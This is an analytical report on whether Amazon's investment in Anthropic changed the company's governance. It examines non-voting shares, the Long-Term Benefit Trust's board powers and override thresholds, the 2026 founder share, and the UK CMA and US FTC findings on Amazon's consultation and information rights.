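# Anthropic's assurance that Amazon's investment left its governance unchanged

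## What Anthropic said and what Amazon bought

Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021 and presented it as a developer that would put safety first. On 25 September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. That day, Anthropic assured the public that the deal left its corporate governance unchanged. Amazon committed another $4 billion in November 2024, and more in 2026. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon was projected to own 14.7% of the company and Google, its other big technology investor, 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

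The assurance holds if read literally. Amazon received no board seat, its shares generally carry no vote, and no known term of the deal changed Anthropic's legal form or the body that helps choose its directors. The assurance is weaker as a claim of independence in the everyday sense, because Amazon also obtained contractual rights to be consulted and became both a major supplier of Anthropic's computing power and a reseller of its models. Anthropic's September 2023 statement did not address how these ties might affect its decisions.

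Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. If the directors delay a profitable product because they think it is unsafe, they can defend the delay on grounds of public benefit as well as long-run profit. But PBC status doesn't determine who the directors are, and a board that investors had picked could favour investors every time it weighed these interests.

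The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is meant to deal with that problem by giving people with no financial interest in Anthropic a large say in who runs it. Its trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some, and eventually most, of the directors. An investor who could name trustees, or fill enough board seats directly, would defeat that purpose. So when Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, it raised the question of whether the Trust still worked as before.

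### The wording of the assurance

Near the end of its announcement, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, Anthropic wrote that Amazon would take "a minority stake" and added, "Our corporate governance structure remains unchanged". It described the Long Term Benefit Trust as "continuing to guide" the company in accordance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published policy under which it tests new models before release. In a shorter social media post that day, Anthropic wrote, "we'll continue to be overseen by the Long Term Benefit Trust".

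"Overseen" suggests more power than "guide" does. A company can ignore an adviser who guides it, whereas oversight suggests some power to act when the company goes wrong. Which word was more accurate depends on how many directors the Trust could elect at the time. "Minority stake" is also less precise than it sounds. It means ownership of less than half of a company, but doesn't specify the investor's voting power or any contractual rights.

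Anthropic did not mention board seats in the announcement. The best-known part of the assurance came first from Amazon, which told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, that it would not gain a board seat and that its position was a minority one. In the same report, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had obtained the money "in a way that allows it to prioritise safety". That is a larger claim than the one about governance structure, and Amodei did not explain which terms of the deal supported it.

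When Amazon paid the second part of its investment on 27 March 2024, CNBC reported that Amazon "won't have an Anthropic board seat, the company said". The passage is quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Spends $2.75 Billion on AI Startup Anthropic*, and it doesn't make clear whether "the company" is Amazon or Anthropic.

Both companies became more explicit after the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments in April 2024 on whether their partnership amounted to a merger. Amazon replied that its investment gave it neither a director nor an observer on Anthropic's board, the news site PYMNTS reported. An observer attends board meetings without a vote, which can help an investor learn about a company's plans early. Anthropic told CNBC more generally that it operated independently of Amazon, according to CryptoSlate's *Amazon, Microsoft AI partnerships face potential UK antitrust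 probe*.

When the CMA opened a formal inquiry on 8 August 2024, Anthropic said that Amazon had no seat on its board. "We are an independent company," it added, and its partnerships and investors "do not diminish our corporate governance independence" or its "freedom to partner with others". PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Launches Merger Inquiry Into Amazon Partnership With Anthropic* quotes the statement. Amazon went further that day, when a spokesperson told CNBC that it held "no board seat nor decision-making power", according to SiliconANGLE's *UK antitrust regulator launches probe into Amazon’s Anthropic partnership* (2024).

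In July, Anthropic had used almost the same sentence about Google's investment (ABC News, *Google's partnership with AI startup Anthropic faces scrutiny from UK competition watchdog*). It used the sentence again in September, after the CMA had cleared the Amazon deal (Silicon UK, *UK Competition Regulator Clears $4bn Amazon Anthropic AI Deal*). The assurance is therefore a standing position on investors in general, and weak evidence about the particular terms Amazon had negotiated.

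When Anthropic announced another $4 billion from Amazon in November 2024, it repeated very little of this. It wrote in its post, *Powering the next generation of AI development with AWS*, that the money would bring Amazon's total to $8 billion "while maintaining their position as a minority investor". Minority status rules out less than the other parts of the assurance, and the post did not mention board seats, the Trust or Anthropic's status as a PBC. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the new investment gave Amazon no seat on either the board or the Trust, so the assurance seems to have still stood.

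### The deals

In September 2023, outsiders knew of Anthropic's assurance but almost none of the investment's terms. The chief executives of Anthropic and of Amazon's cloud division declined to tell Reuters how large Amazon's stake would be or at what valuation. Confino (2023) gave the investment amounts in *What is Anthropic?*, but Amazon declined to explain the deal's structure further.

Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives more detail on the structure. Amazon invested through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed conditions. The table lists the payments with the commercial arrangements that the companies announced alongside them. AWS is Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing division. Trainium and Inferentia are Amazon's own AI chips. Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers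 use AI models from several developers.

| Date | Amount | Form | Cloud, chips and access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion | Convertible notes | AWS becomes Anthropic's primary cloud provider for critical work. Anthropic uses Trainium and Inferentia chips and helps develop later versions. Amazon's developers and AWS customers build on Claude through Bedrock. |
| March 2024 | $2.75 billion | Convertible notes | Second part of the 2023 deal, under the same partnership. |
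| From November 2024 | $4 billion, in instalments to the end of 2025 | Convertible notes | AWS also becomes primary training partner. Anthropic is to train and deploy its future models on Amazon's chips. AWS customers get early access to fine-tuning (adapting a model with their own data) on new Claude models. |

The instalments in the last row are calculated from Amazon's reported note purchases. Amazon reported buying $5.3 billion of notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024. The first two payments made up $4 billion of that, so Amazon had paid about $1.3 billion of the new commitment by the end of 2024. It bought another $1.3 billion of notes in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the fourth, which completed the $8 billion.

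Neither company explained in its announcement how the form of the investment bears on the assurance. Amazon says its first notes converted into shares only in the first quarter of 2025, and that those shares were nonvoting preferred stock. For more than a year after Anthropic announced a "minority stake", Amazon's investment therefore consisted of loans that could convert into shares, and lenders do not vote as shareholders do. This supports the claim that Amazon gained no votes, but it is little evidence about Amazon's influence, since a loan agreement can carry conditions and a noteholder has every reason to care what the shares will be worth. By the end of 2025, Amazon valued its remaining notes at about $45.8 billion and its preferred stock at about $14.8 billion, on an outlay of $8 billion.

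Under the 2023 deal, either company could trigger the further $2.75 billion, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral. This favoured Anthropic because Amazon could not easily withhold the money to get its way on another matter, though Amazon could also insist on investing it and so enlarge its eventual holding. The 2026 agreement is less generous on this point because Amazon made up to $20 billion of future investment depend on "certain commercial milestones".

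Commercial terms mattered from the start. CMA's *Amazon.com, Inc's partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that the Bedrock commitments were non-exclusive, and Anthropic kept using Google's chips and selling through Google's cloud. Still, Adam Selipsky, then head of AWS, told Reuters that future versions of Claude would be on Bedrock "for many years to come". GeekWire, citing a report in The Information, wrote that a key point for Amazon in the 2024 round was Anthropic's pledge to use Amazon's chips instead of the Nvidia processors it preferred. If that is right, Amazon used a funding round to change an important technical choice without needing a board seat.

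### An early doubt

Soon after the first announcement, a commenter raised this kind of worry in an online discussion among people who follow AI safety. The commenter granted that Amazon was, in a sense, just another minority investor, but argued that a trillion-dollar company was now making Anthropic central to its AI strategy and had many ways to cause it difficulty through AWS. The commenter expected more pressure to commercialise aggressively, and wanted Anthropic's leadership to explain how the investment fitted with its earlier commitments to give the Trust decision-making power.

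One participant replied that Google already held a large share, so Anthropic could turn to either company for money if the other pressed too hard. This is a good argument about threats but a weaker one about commercial pressure, because the two investors want much the same thing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, pointed out that both rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models. Both also do better when Anthropic sells more. Having two such backers makes it easier for Anthropic to leave one of them, but both still have the same reason to want it to grow.

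Another participant doubted that Anthropic could say anything useful in reply. If the legal structure had not changed and the concern was about informal pressure, outsiders would learn nothing from a promise to handle that pressure well. The participant thought it better to look at binding commitments and at what the company did. This seems right but a little too lenient, since Anthropic could have published the consultation terms or the conditions attached to the notes. Its 2024 statements about independence touch on the same concern, but Anthropic made them in response to a regulator's inquiry, and they don't include those details.

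### Three claims to test

"Governance unchanged" and "independent company" tend to run together in discussion of the deal. They are easier to check as separate claims:

1. Amazon received no vote and no board seat.
2. The Trust and the PBC form stayed as they were.
3. Anthropic's decisions stayed independent of Amazon.

In September 2023 Anthropic said only that its structure was unchanged. It named the Trust, and its statement also covered the PBC form by implication. It confirmed in August 2024 that Amazon had no board seat, eleven months after Amazon had said so. None of the statements above covered voting rights, so the evidence on those comes from Amazon's accounts and the filings for the listing.

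Anthropic asserted its independence in broad terms in 2024, but its longer sentence covers only the independence of its corporate governance and its freedom to work with other partners. A company can keep both and still drop a plan because its main supplier would dislike it. Outsiders can check board seats and share classes against documents, but they would have to look for this kind of influence in the company's decisions, most of which are private.

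The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposed the British review, argued for the wider conclusion that Amazon could not meaningfully control Anthropic. Its *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Amazon-Anthropic Partnership* (2024) based this on the absence of any report that Amazon had a role in running either the corporation or the Trust. That inference is too quick, because British merger law also recognises material influence, a lower level of control that can exist without votes or seats. The Competition and Markets Authority considered whether Amazon had material influence but closed the case on other grounds without deciding, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*.

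Anthropic's 2023 statement described the effect of a deal, and "remains unchanged" is in the present tense. The social media post looks ahead ("we'll continue to be overseen"), but it gives no time period and includes no promise to leave the Trust's powers alone. Anthropic was free to change its structure later, and it did so for the 2026 listing. EconoTimes reported that a company belonging to the founders was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. That change would count against the 2023 assurance only if Amazon's investment had required or caused it.

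## Votes, board seats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders usually control a company through its board. They elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors choose the chief executive. In its 2023 account of the Trust, Anthropic argued that these arrangements push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic created the Trust to counter that pressure. Amazon could have weakened the Trust by getting votes, or by joining other shareholders to take away the Trust's powers.

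### Who elects the directors

The Trust holds special stock called Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two and finally three.

Voting shareholders elected the other directors. Anthropic reserved one of those seats for investors in its 2023 Series C funding round and later rounds. Amazon invested after the Series C but had no say in who filled the seat, because neither its notes nor the preferred stock they converted into carried a vote for directors.

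Amazon has no formal part in choosing the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and the trustees elect their own successors to one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about these appointments, but Morley and colleagues mention no duty to consult investors.

When Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that the Trust would continue to oversee it, the trustees had not yet elected a director. Time reported in May 2024 that their first choice was Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent. Until then, the trustees had one unfilled seat on a five-seat board and a right to advance notice of certain major decisions, so Anthropic's word "guide" described their role more accurately than "oversee".

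According to Time, the Trust's share of the board would rise to two seats in July 2024 and to three in November, because Anthropic had passed its fundraising milestones. Under the company's charter, the last step was to come on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Amazon paid the $2.75 billion that completed its first investment in March 2024, eight months before that November. Its money, along with Google's, therefore probably brought the Trust's majority forward by about two and a half years. If so, the deal's most visible effect on Anthropic's formal governance was to strengthen the Trust.

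The trustees took much longer to use their right to elect a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes an Anthropic statement of 14 April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. That majority ended when Kreps resigned in May. The trustees had not replaced him by early October, some six weeks before the listing, according to a LessWrong post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board then had seven seats, with three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

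### What it takes to override the Trust

The right to elect directors is worth little if someone else can cancel it. Morley and colleagues describe several ways to change the Trust. The trustees can agree a change with the shareholders, and could also agree one with the directors until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe", and its lawyers wrote more directly that it "safeguards the interests of stockholders".

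Neither account gave the size of the supermajority. Zach Stein-Perlman found it in 2024 by getting the charter from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, on his blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the clause, which allows shareholders to approve a change either in separate votes by three groups or in a single vote. The thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust's final step.

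| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or a single vote of all voting shares, leaving out the Trust's | 75% | 85% |

Changing the charter's rules on the Trust also required the support of 75% of the directors, which means four on a board of five. While the trustees had elected only one director, the other four could have given the board's approval on their own. Once the trustees had elected three, at least two of those three would have had to agree to weaken the Trust, and the trustees could remove a director who seemed likely to do so.

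The clause excludes non-voting preferred stock from both kinds of vote. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, likewise told Time in May 2024 that Amazon and Google had no voting shares, could not elect directors, and would not count towards a supermajority to rewrite the Trust's rules. Amazon also could not have blocked an override by withholding its support, because the percentages apply only to voting shares. On this point, the charter supports Anthropic's assurance more firmly than the company's public statements did.

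### How strong is the Trust?

Before seeing the charter, Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that the Trust might be powerless. He worried that a few investors, "perhaps Amazon and Google", controlled a large fraction of the shares and could easily reach a supermajority. The charter removed his worry about Amazon and Google, though he called it only a small positive update.

His broader argument doesn't depend on who the investors are. Even if shareholders never used their power to override the Trust, trustees who knew about it could avoid doing anything shareholders disliked. A Harvard Law paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June raised a similar problem. It rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but said that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. That slightly overstates what outside investors could do alone. Under the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained, they needed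 the founders' agreement unless they could gather 75%, and later 85%, of all votes.

The argument still applies to Amazon to some extent. Venture investors with voting shares want Anthropic to make money, as Amazon does, so their power over the trustees could serve Amazon's interests without Amazon casting a vote. But this would have been true before Amazon invested, so it's hard to call it a change the deal made.

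Stein-Perlman was also uneasy about a clause that lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders, "enforce" the Trust. This is probably less alarming than it sounds, because the Trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected it, so Delaware law allows the trust agreement to name others to enforce it. As Morley and colleagues describe the clause, shareholders qualify by their percentage of the company's equity, with no mention of votes. If non-voting shares count, Amazon might be able to take the trustees to court, although only to hold them to the Trust's stated purpose.

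Anthropic defends the override by describing the Trust as an experiment. It wrote that such structures are rarely right at the first attempt, and that the thresholds rise because the company will have learned more and the stakes will be higher. This is a good reason to have a way of correcting mistakes, but a less convincing one for giving that power to shareholders, whose financial interests the Trust is supposed to balance. It also doesn't explain the secrecy, which was Stein-Perlman's main objection. He wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement so that outsiders could judge, and didn't claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

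Anthropic filed the trust agreement as a public exhibit to its listing documents on 26 October 2026, three years after it announced the Trust, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Earlier that month, loops had read the latest charter, found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the agreement.

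Israel himself pointed to another limit. Directors the Trust elects still owe legal duties to Anthropic's shareholders, and he thought this was one reason they could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. They owe those duties to shareholders in general, including those without votes. Amazon therefore has some claim on the directors' attention, but no more per share than any other shareholder.

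### Amazon's and Google's stakes

Google's position is much like Amazon's. In May 2024, a person familiar with the matter told Time that each company owned less than 15% of Anthropic. Advisor Perspectives (2026) put Google's stake at 14% in March 2026 and roughly estimated Amazon's at 15% to 20%. When Anthropic listed on 19 November, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg reported from the final prospectus. Both stakes were entirely Class N, the non-voting stock that Anthropic issues mainly to strategic business partners.

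Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have none of the general vote, so they cannot vote, separately or together, to elect directors or override the Trust. Their large non-voting stakes do make each voting share count for more than it otherwise would. Before the listing, this favoured the founders and the investors with voting stock.

Amazon could still increase its stake considerably, because it kept some of its convertible notes. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the share counts. After the listing, Amazon held 1.94 billion of about 13.22 billion shares, or 14.6%. The remaining notes can convert into another 1.55 billion Class N shares, which would give Amazon 3.48 billion of about 14.77 billion shares, or 23.6%.

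Amazon can convert notes only while its stake stays at or below 12%, a cap it chose not to waive for the listing. At the end of each quarter, more notes convert if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic must repay in cash any that are left when they mature. It is unclear whether Google has a similar limit, because Rijo's summary of the listing contracts mentions a cap only for Amazon.

Amazon's 14.6% holding is apparently above the 12% cap, even though Amazon converted notes into 293 million shares at the listing. The most likely explanation is that the contract measures the 12% against a larger number than the shares now outstanding. If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, that number is about 16.1 billion, of which its 1.94 billion shares are 12%. This is between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors reaches by adding employees'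 options, unvested stock, Amazon's remaining notes and some smaller claims. Neither Cape Fear Advisors nor Lichtenberg gives the contract's definition, so this is only an inference from the numbers.

The cap is a weak safeguard for Anthropic because Amazon can waive it. The kind of share Amazon receives is what keeps it from gaining power as its notes convert. Even with 23.6% of the company in Class N stock, Amazon would still have no vote for directors.

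### Two limits on "non-voting"

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares have no vote "except as otherwise required by law". Delaware law, for example, generally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would change that class's rights for the worse. Amazon and Google would be the largest outside voters in such a ballot, and they would probably vote much the same way, since both would want to protect the same shares. They could use this vote to resist a change that hurt Class N, but not to choose directors or set Anthropic's policy.

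The other limit is that Amazon could choose who gets votes by selling its stake, though it can't turn the stake into votes for itself. Class N shares generally become Class A shares, with one vote each, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold all the Class N stock, a single such buyer of Amazon's whole stake would own about 18% of Class A. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyer would have about 9% of the general vote.

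### What changed in 2026

The most important change to Anthropic's governance came with the listing, three years after Amazon's first investment. The company now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
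| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Lichtenberg (2026) describes Class F, the founder share, in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. New share issues can't dilute Class F's 50.1% of the votes. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as those of Class A. Class F ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company.

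The founder share lets the founders decide who fills every board seat except those of the Trust's directors, on whom it gives them no vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the Trust and the founders' company can together elect the whole board. Outside investors therefore lost the seat that Anthropic had reserved for them in 2023, though Amazon lost nothing because it never had a vote for that seat.

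Whether the new structure weakens the Trust depends mostly on the override. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which Popular AI says carries votes on specified protections. Under the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained, the founders would normally have needed investors' support. If Mowshowitz is right, they now need the support of their employees, who, according to Rijo, lose their Class E stock if they leave for a rival. This makes it harder for investors to pressure the Trust and perhaps easier for Anthropic's management to do so.

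Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The Trust's recent membership partly supports his view. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist, and one seat was empty.

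None of the accounts of these changes attributes them to Amazon. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the founders' stock would help insulate them from "outside shareholder pressure". According to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A more plausible reason for the change than Amazon's investment is that the founders were about to sell voting shares to the public. Outside shareholders could include Amazon, but it had no vote, so the founders didn't need 50.1% of the vote to protect themselves from it.

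## Consultation rights and what the regulators found

Amazon had no vote at Anthropic, but it had a contractual right to advise the people running the company. Anthropic left this out of its September 2023 announcement. The public learned of it on 17 October 2024, when the UK's CMA published the full text of its decision on the partnership.

### The rights Amazon obtained

The CMA described two of Amazon's rights in that decision, reached on 27 September. Amazon may consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues", and may raise its concerns about such issues with Anthropic. The CMA blacked out the examples of significant issues, something else Anthropic had agreed to do, and the whole of a third entry. According to a footnote, the third entry comes from a separate section of the document Amazon supplied, with five sub-clauses, so it may cover several rights.

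The CMA made these deletions at the companies' request, for commercial confidentiality. This is normal in merger cases because competitors read the decisions. But outsiders can't check whether the deleted terms go further than advice, and those terms would have been useful evidence about Anthropic's claim that its governance was independent of its investors.

The two visible rights are probably less unusual than they sound. Venture capital funds in the US often ask for a "management rights letter" when they have no board seat, and its standard wording is close to the CMA's description. Google has a similar right to consult and advise under a side letter, a separate contract alongside the investment. The first version of that letter dates from October 2022, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). If that version already contained the right, Anthropic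 had given it to Google eleven months before announcing its deal with Amazon. Amazon's rights would then have extended an existing practice, which fits the literal claim that Anthropic's governance structure was unchanged.

Consultation rights don't let Amazon decide anything, so they are also consistent with its denial of any decision-making power. They are valuable to an investor mostly because it can hear about a plan and object before a decision is made. If Amazon objects, Anthropic's managers know that it also supplies much of their computing power.

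### How the UK test works

The CMA can review a deal only if it counts as a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002. The CMA sets out three conditions, and a completed deal must meet all of them:

1. The two companies cease to be distinct, meaning that they come under common ownership or control. Material influence, the lowest level of control, is enough.
2. Either the target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million, or the two companies together account for at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service.
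3. The CMA refers the deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of its completion, or of learning the material facts if that is later.

An investor has material influence if it can affect how the target company manages its business, including its strategic direction and commercial objectives. The CMA looks at the substance of the relationship more than its legal form. In its Google decision, the CMA listed possible sources of influence including votes, board seats, supply contracts and financial dependence, as when a lender could threaten to withdraw loans over a policy it disliked. The CMA may also consider whether a company would be less willing to pursue a strategy because it expected a conflict with the investor, which is especially hard to detect because the investor never has to ask for anything.

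The CMA opened its formal inquiry in August 2024 after its staff found a reasonable chance that the deal would need in-depth investigation. It closed the case seven weeks later because the deal did not meet the second condition. Anthropic's UK turnover had not exceeded £70 million in its last financial year. The CMA also tried various ways of describing and measuring what the two companies supplied, and none gave them a 25% share.

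The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It wrote that consultation and advice rights could in principle contribute to such a finding, as could dependence on one supplier of computing power. But Anthropic's UK sales were too small to meet this test, so the result would have been the same even if Amazon had controlled Anthropic outright.

### What Amazon and its critics argued

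Amazon consistently denied having material influence. According to Tech Monitor, it also told Reuters that the partnership raised no competition concerns and did not meet the CMA's threshold for review. The CMA agreed about the threshold but only noted Amazon's denial of material influence.

A coalition of civil society groups had argued the opposite in May 2024, in Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). They wrote that several parts of the deal seemed to show material influence: Anthropic's reliance on Amazon as its main cloud provider, its apparent obligation to use Amazon's chips, Amazon customers' early access to Anthropic's models, and the $4 billion investment. They expected the money to discourage Anthropic from competing directly with Amazon.

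The coalition was working from public announcements, five months before the consultation rights became known, so it based its case on commercial ties. It gave no example of Anthropic changing a decision to suit Amazon. Its closest example involved another company, Mistral, a French AI developer known for open-source models, which launched a closed model on the day it announced an investment from Microsoft. The timing may have been a coincidence.

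CCIA, a trade body for computer and communications companies, supported Amazon, arguing that it was taking only a minority stake, that the deal was not exclusive and that Anthropic remained free to find other partners. It also warned that large companies would become less willing to fund young ones if the CMA treated investments as mergers without objective signs of influence, such as majority ownership, board seats or veto rights.

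That warning may be right, but it concerns how far merger law should reach, and Amazon could have influence whether or not the law ought to cover it. CCIA's list of objective signs is also narrower than the CMA's guidance, which covers supply contracts and financial dependence. The point about exclusivity is stronger, because a customer that can buy elsewhere has less reason to give way to a supplier.

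### The Google decision

The CMA did reach a conclusion on material influence in its separate review of Google's partnership with Anthropic, deciding on 19 November 2024 that Google had no such influence over the company.

| | Amazon, 27 September 2024 | Google, 19 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Not decided | None |
| UK turnover above £70 million | No | No |
| 25% share of UK supply | No | Not decided |
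| Outcome | No power to review | No power to review |

The CMA's lack of a finding on Amazon's influence over Anthropic does not imply suspicion. The CMA noted that Google and Anthropic both offered leading AI models, so a 25% share of supply was probably harder to rule out for them than for Amazon and Anthropic. If so, the CMA had to resolve the question of influence to settle the Google case, but not the Amazon case.

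The CMA reached its conclusion partly because Google held only non-voting shares and had no right to a board seat. Anthropic also confirmed that, to its knowledge, none of the Trust's trustees worked or had worked at Google. The CMA observed that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and that their interests might differ from Google's. It thought Google was unlikely to gain material influence through these rights alone, and found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests in practice.

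The CMA also read many of the two companies' internal documents. These showed extensive contact, but most of it was technical and concerned the computing and distribution agreements. None of the agreements on computing, distribution or funding let Google materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy, for example by requiring Google's consent to a course of action. The American law firm Weil noted that the CMA had focused particularly on the fact that the supply and distribution agreements were not exclusive.

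Much of this reasoning would also apply to Amazon, which has no votes or board seat and whose computing and distribution agreements are not exclusive. If Google's consultation rights were weak because Amazon and others had similar ones, Amazon's were weak for the same reason.

This argument is weaker where the investors agree. Amazon and Google would give Anthropic opposite advice about whose chips to buy, but probably the same advice about releasing new models sooner. On that question, several investors with the right to advise could put more pressure on Anthropic than one could.

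The CMA's reasoning about supply is the hardest part to apply to Amazon. The CMA wrote that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on only one, and first cited Anthropic's purchases of computing power from Amazon, "its primary cloud provider". Amazon's strong position was therefore part of the reason Google's looked weak. The CMA blacked out the percentages, so readers can't tell from its decision how far Anthropic could have managed without Amazon in 2023. It described what Anthropic's documents showed about Google but published no such account for Amazon.

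### The American study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry before the CMA did. In January 2024 it ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel companies to do so without alleging that any of them broke the law. The companies provided material through September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings on 17 January 2025.

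The orders covered almost exactly the matters on which Anthropic's assurance depends. The FTC asked each company for documents showing one partner's influence over the other, including over product launches, prices and staffing, and for the subjects and dates of their regular meetings. Staff therefore had much better evidence than outsiders do, but they had to protect the companies' confidential information. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) usually attributes a term to "at least one partnership" without naming the companies.

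The study covered only three partnerships: Amazon with Anthropic, Google with Anthropic, and Microsoft with OpenAI. So when staff wrote that "multiple" partnerships had a feature, at least one of Anthropic's must have had it, although that could have been the one with Google. A feature of "at least one" partnership might not involve Anthropic.

Staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult or advise the AI developer. This finding can reasonably be read to include Amazon, because the CMA described the same right in its decision. At least one cloud company also received advance notice of important decisions. It could be Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the visible text of the CMA's decision doesn't show which.

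If it was Amazon, then Amazon had a right to advance notice much like the trustees' own, as well as a right to advise management. Until the trustees elected a director in 2024, its everyday access might have differed little from theirs.

The FTC staff thought consultation rights could give the companies a way to influence developers. They found that the companies had used these rights to different extents, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations. This variation matters for the assurance because a right that Amazon never used would have had little effect on Anthropic's decisions. The published findings don't show which partner used its rights most.

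At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing new models on its own service before they reached its partner's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for its direct customers. One cloud company said its core request was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer's own service.

A rule like this prevents a developer from trying a model on its own service first, as a precaution, and watching how people use it before sending it to a partner's customers. The developer can still hold back a model it considers unsafe, but only by holding it back everywhere. If Anthropic accepted such a rule from Amazon, it gave up some control over releases without any change to its board. Staff did not identify the partnership with this rule, so it could be the one between Anthropic and Amazon.

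At least one cloud company could see revenue and customer numbers from the developer's direct sales, and it tracked the revenue weekly. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One company told the FTC that such financial information was "very sensitive". FTC staff also found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, so at least one of Anthropic's partnerships did.

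Amazon runs Bedrock, so it would see how much its customers used Claude there even if it owned no shares. But a cloud provider wouldn't normally have information from Anthropic's direct sales. An investor that knows a company's finances in detail can tell when the company most needs money, which is also when the investor's advice will be hardest to ignore. In a blog post on the study, the FTC staff left open how the cloud companies share what they learn among their investment, cloud and AI teams.

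The documents also showed that at least some of the five companies saw a full takeover of a developer by its cloud partner as possible, while others were less receptive. The published text doesn't connect either view to Amazon or Anthropic.

### The commissioners' objections and later action

The FTC staff identified several "areas to watch", including the possibility that developers would find it costly to change cloud providers. They did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally or try to measure the partnerships' effect on competition, and they said their work was neither a formal legal analysis nor an economic one.

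Two of the agency's commissioners objected to that part. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it speculation and advised people to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions, even about those partnerships. He still voted to publish the findings because he thought the company documents added valuable information and the public deserved to know how the deals worked.

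Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns but thought the study left "no doubt" that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested the agency might next examine whether agreements between such companies restrict free speech in consumer products.

Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak rejected the forecasts but didn't dispute the description of the contracts. The findings on consultation, model releases and access to information come from that description, not from the forecasts.

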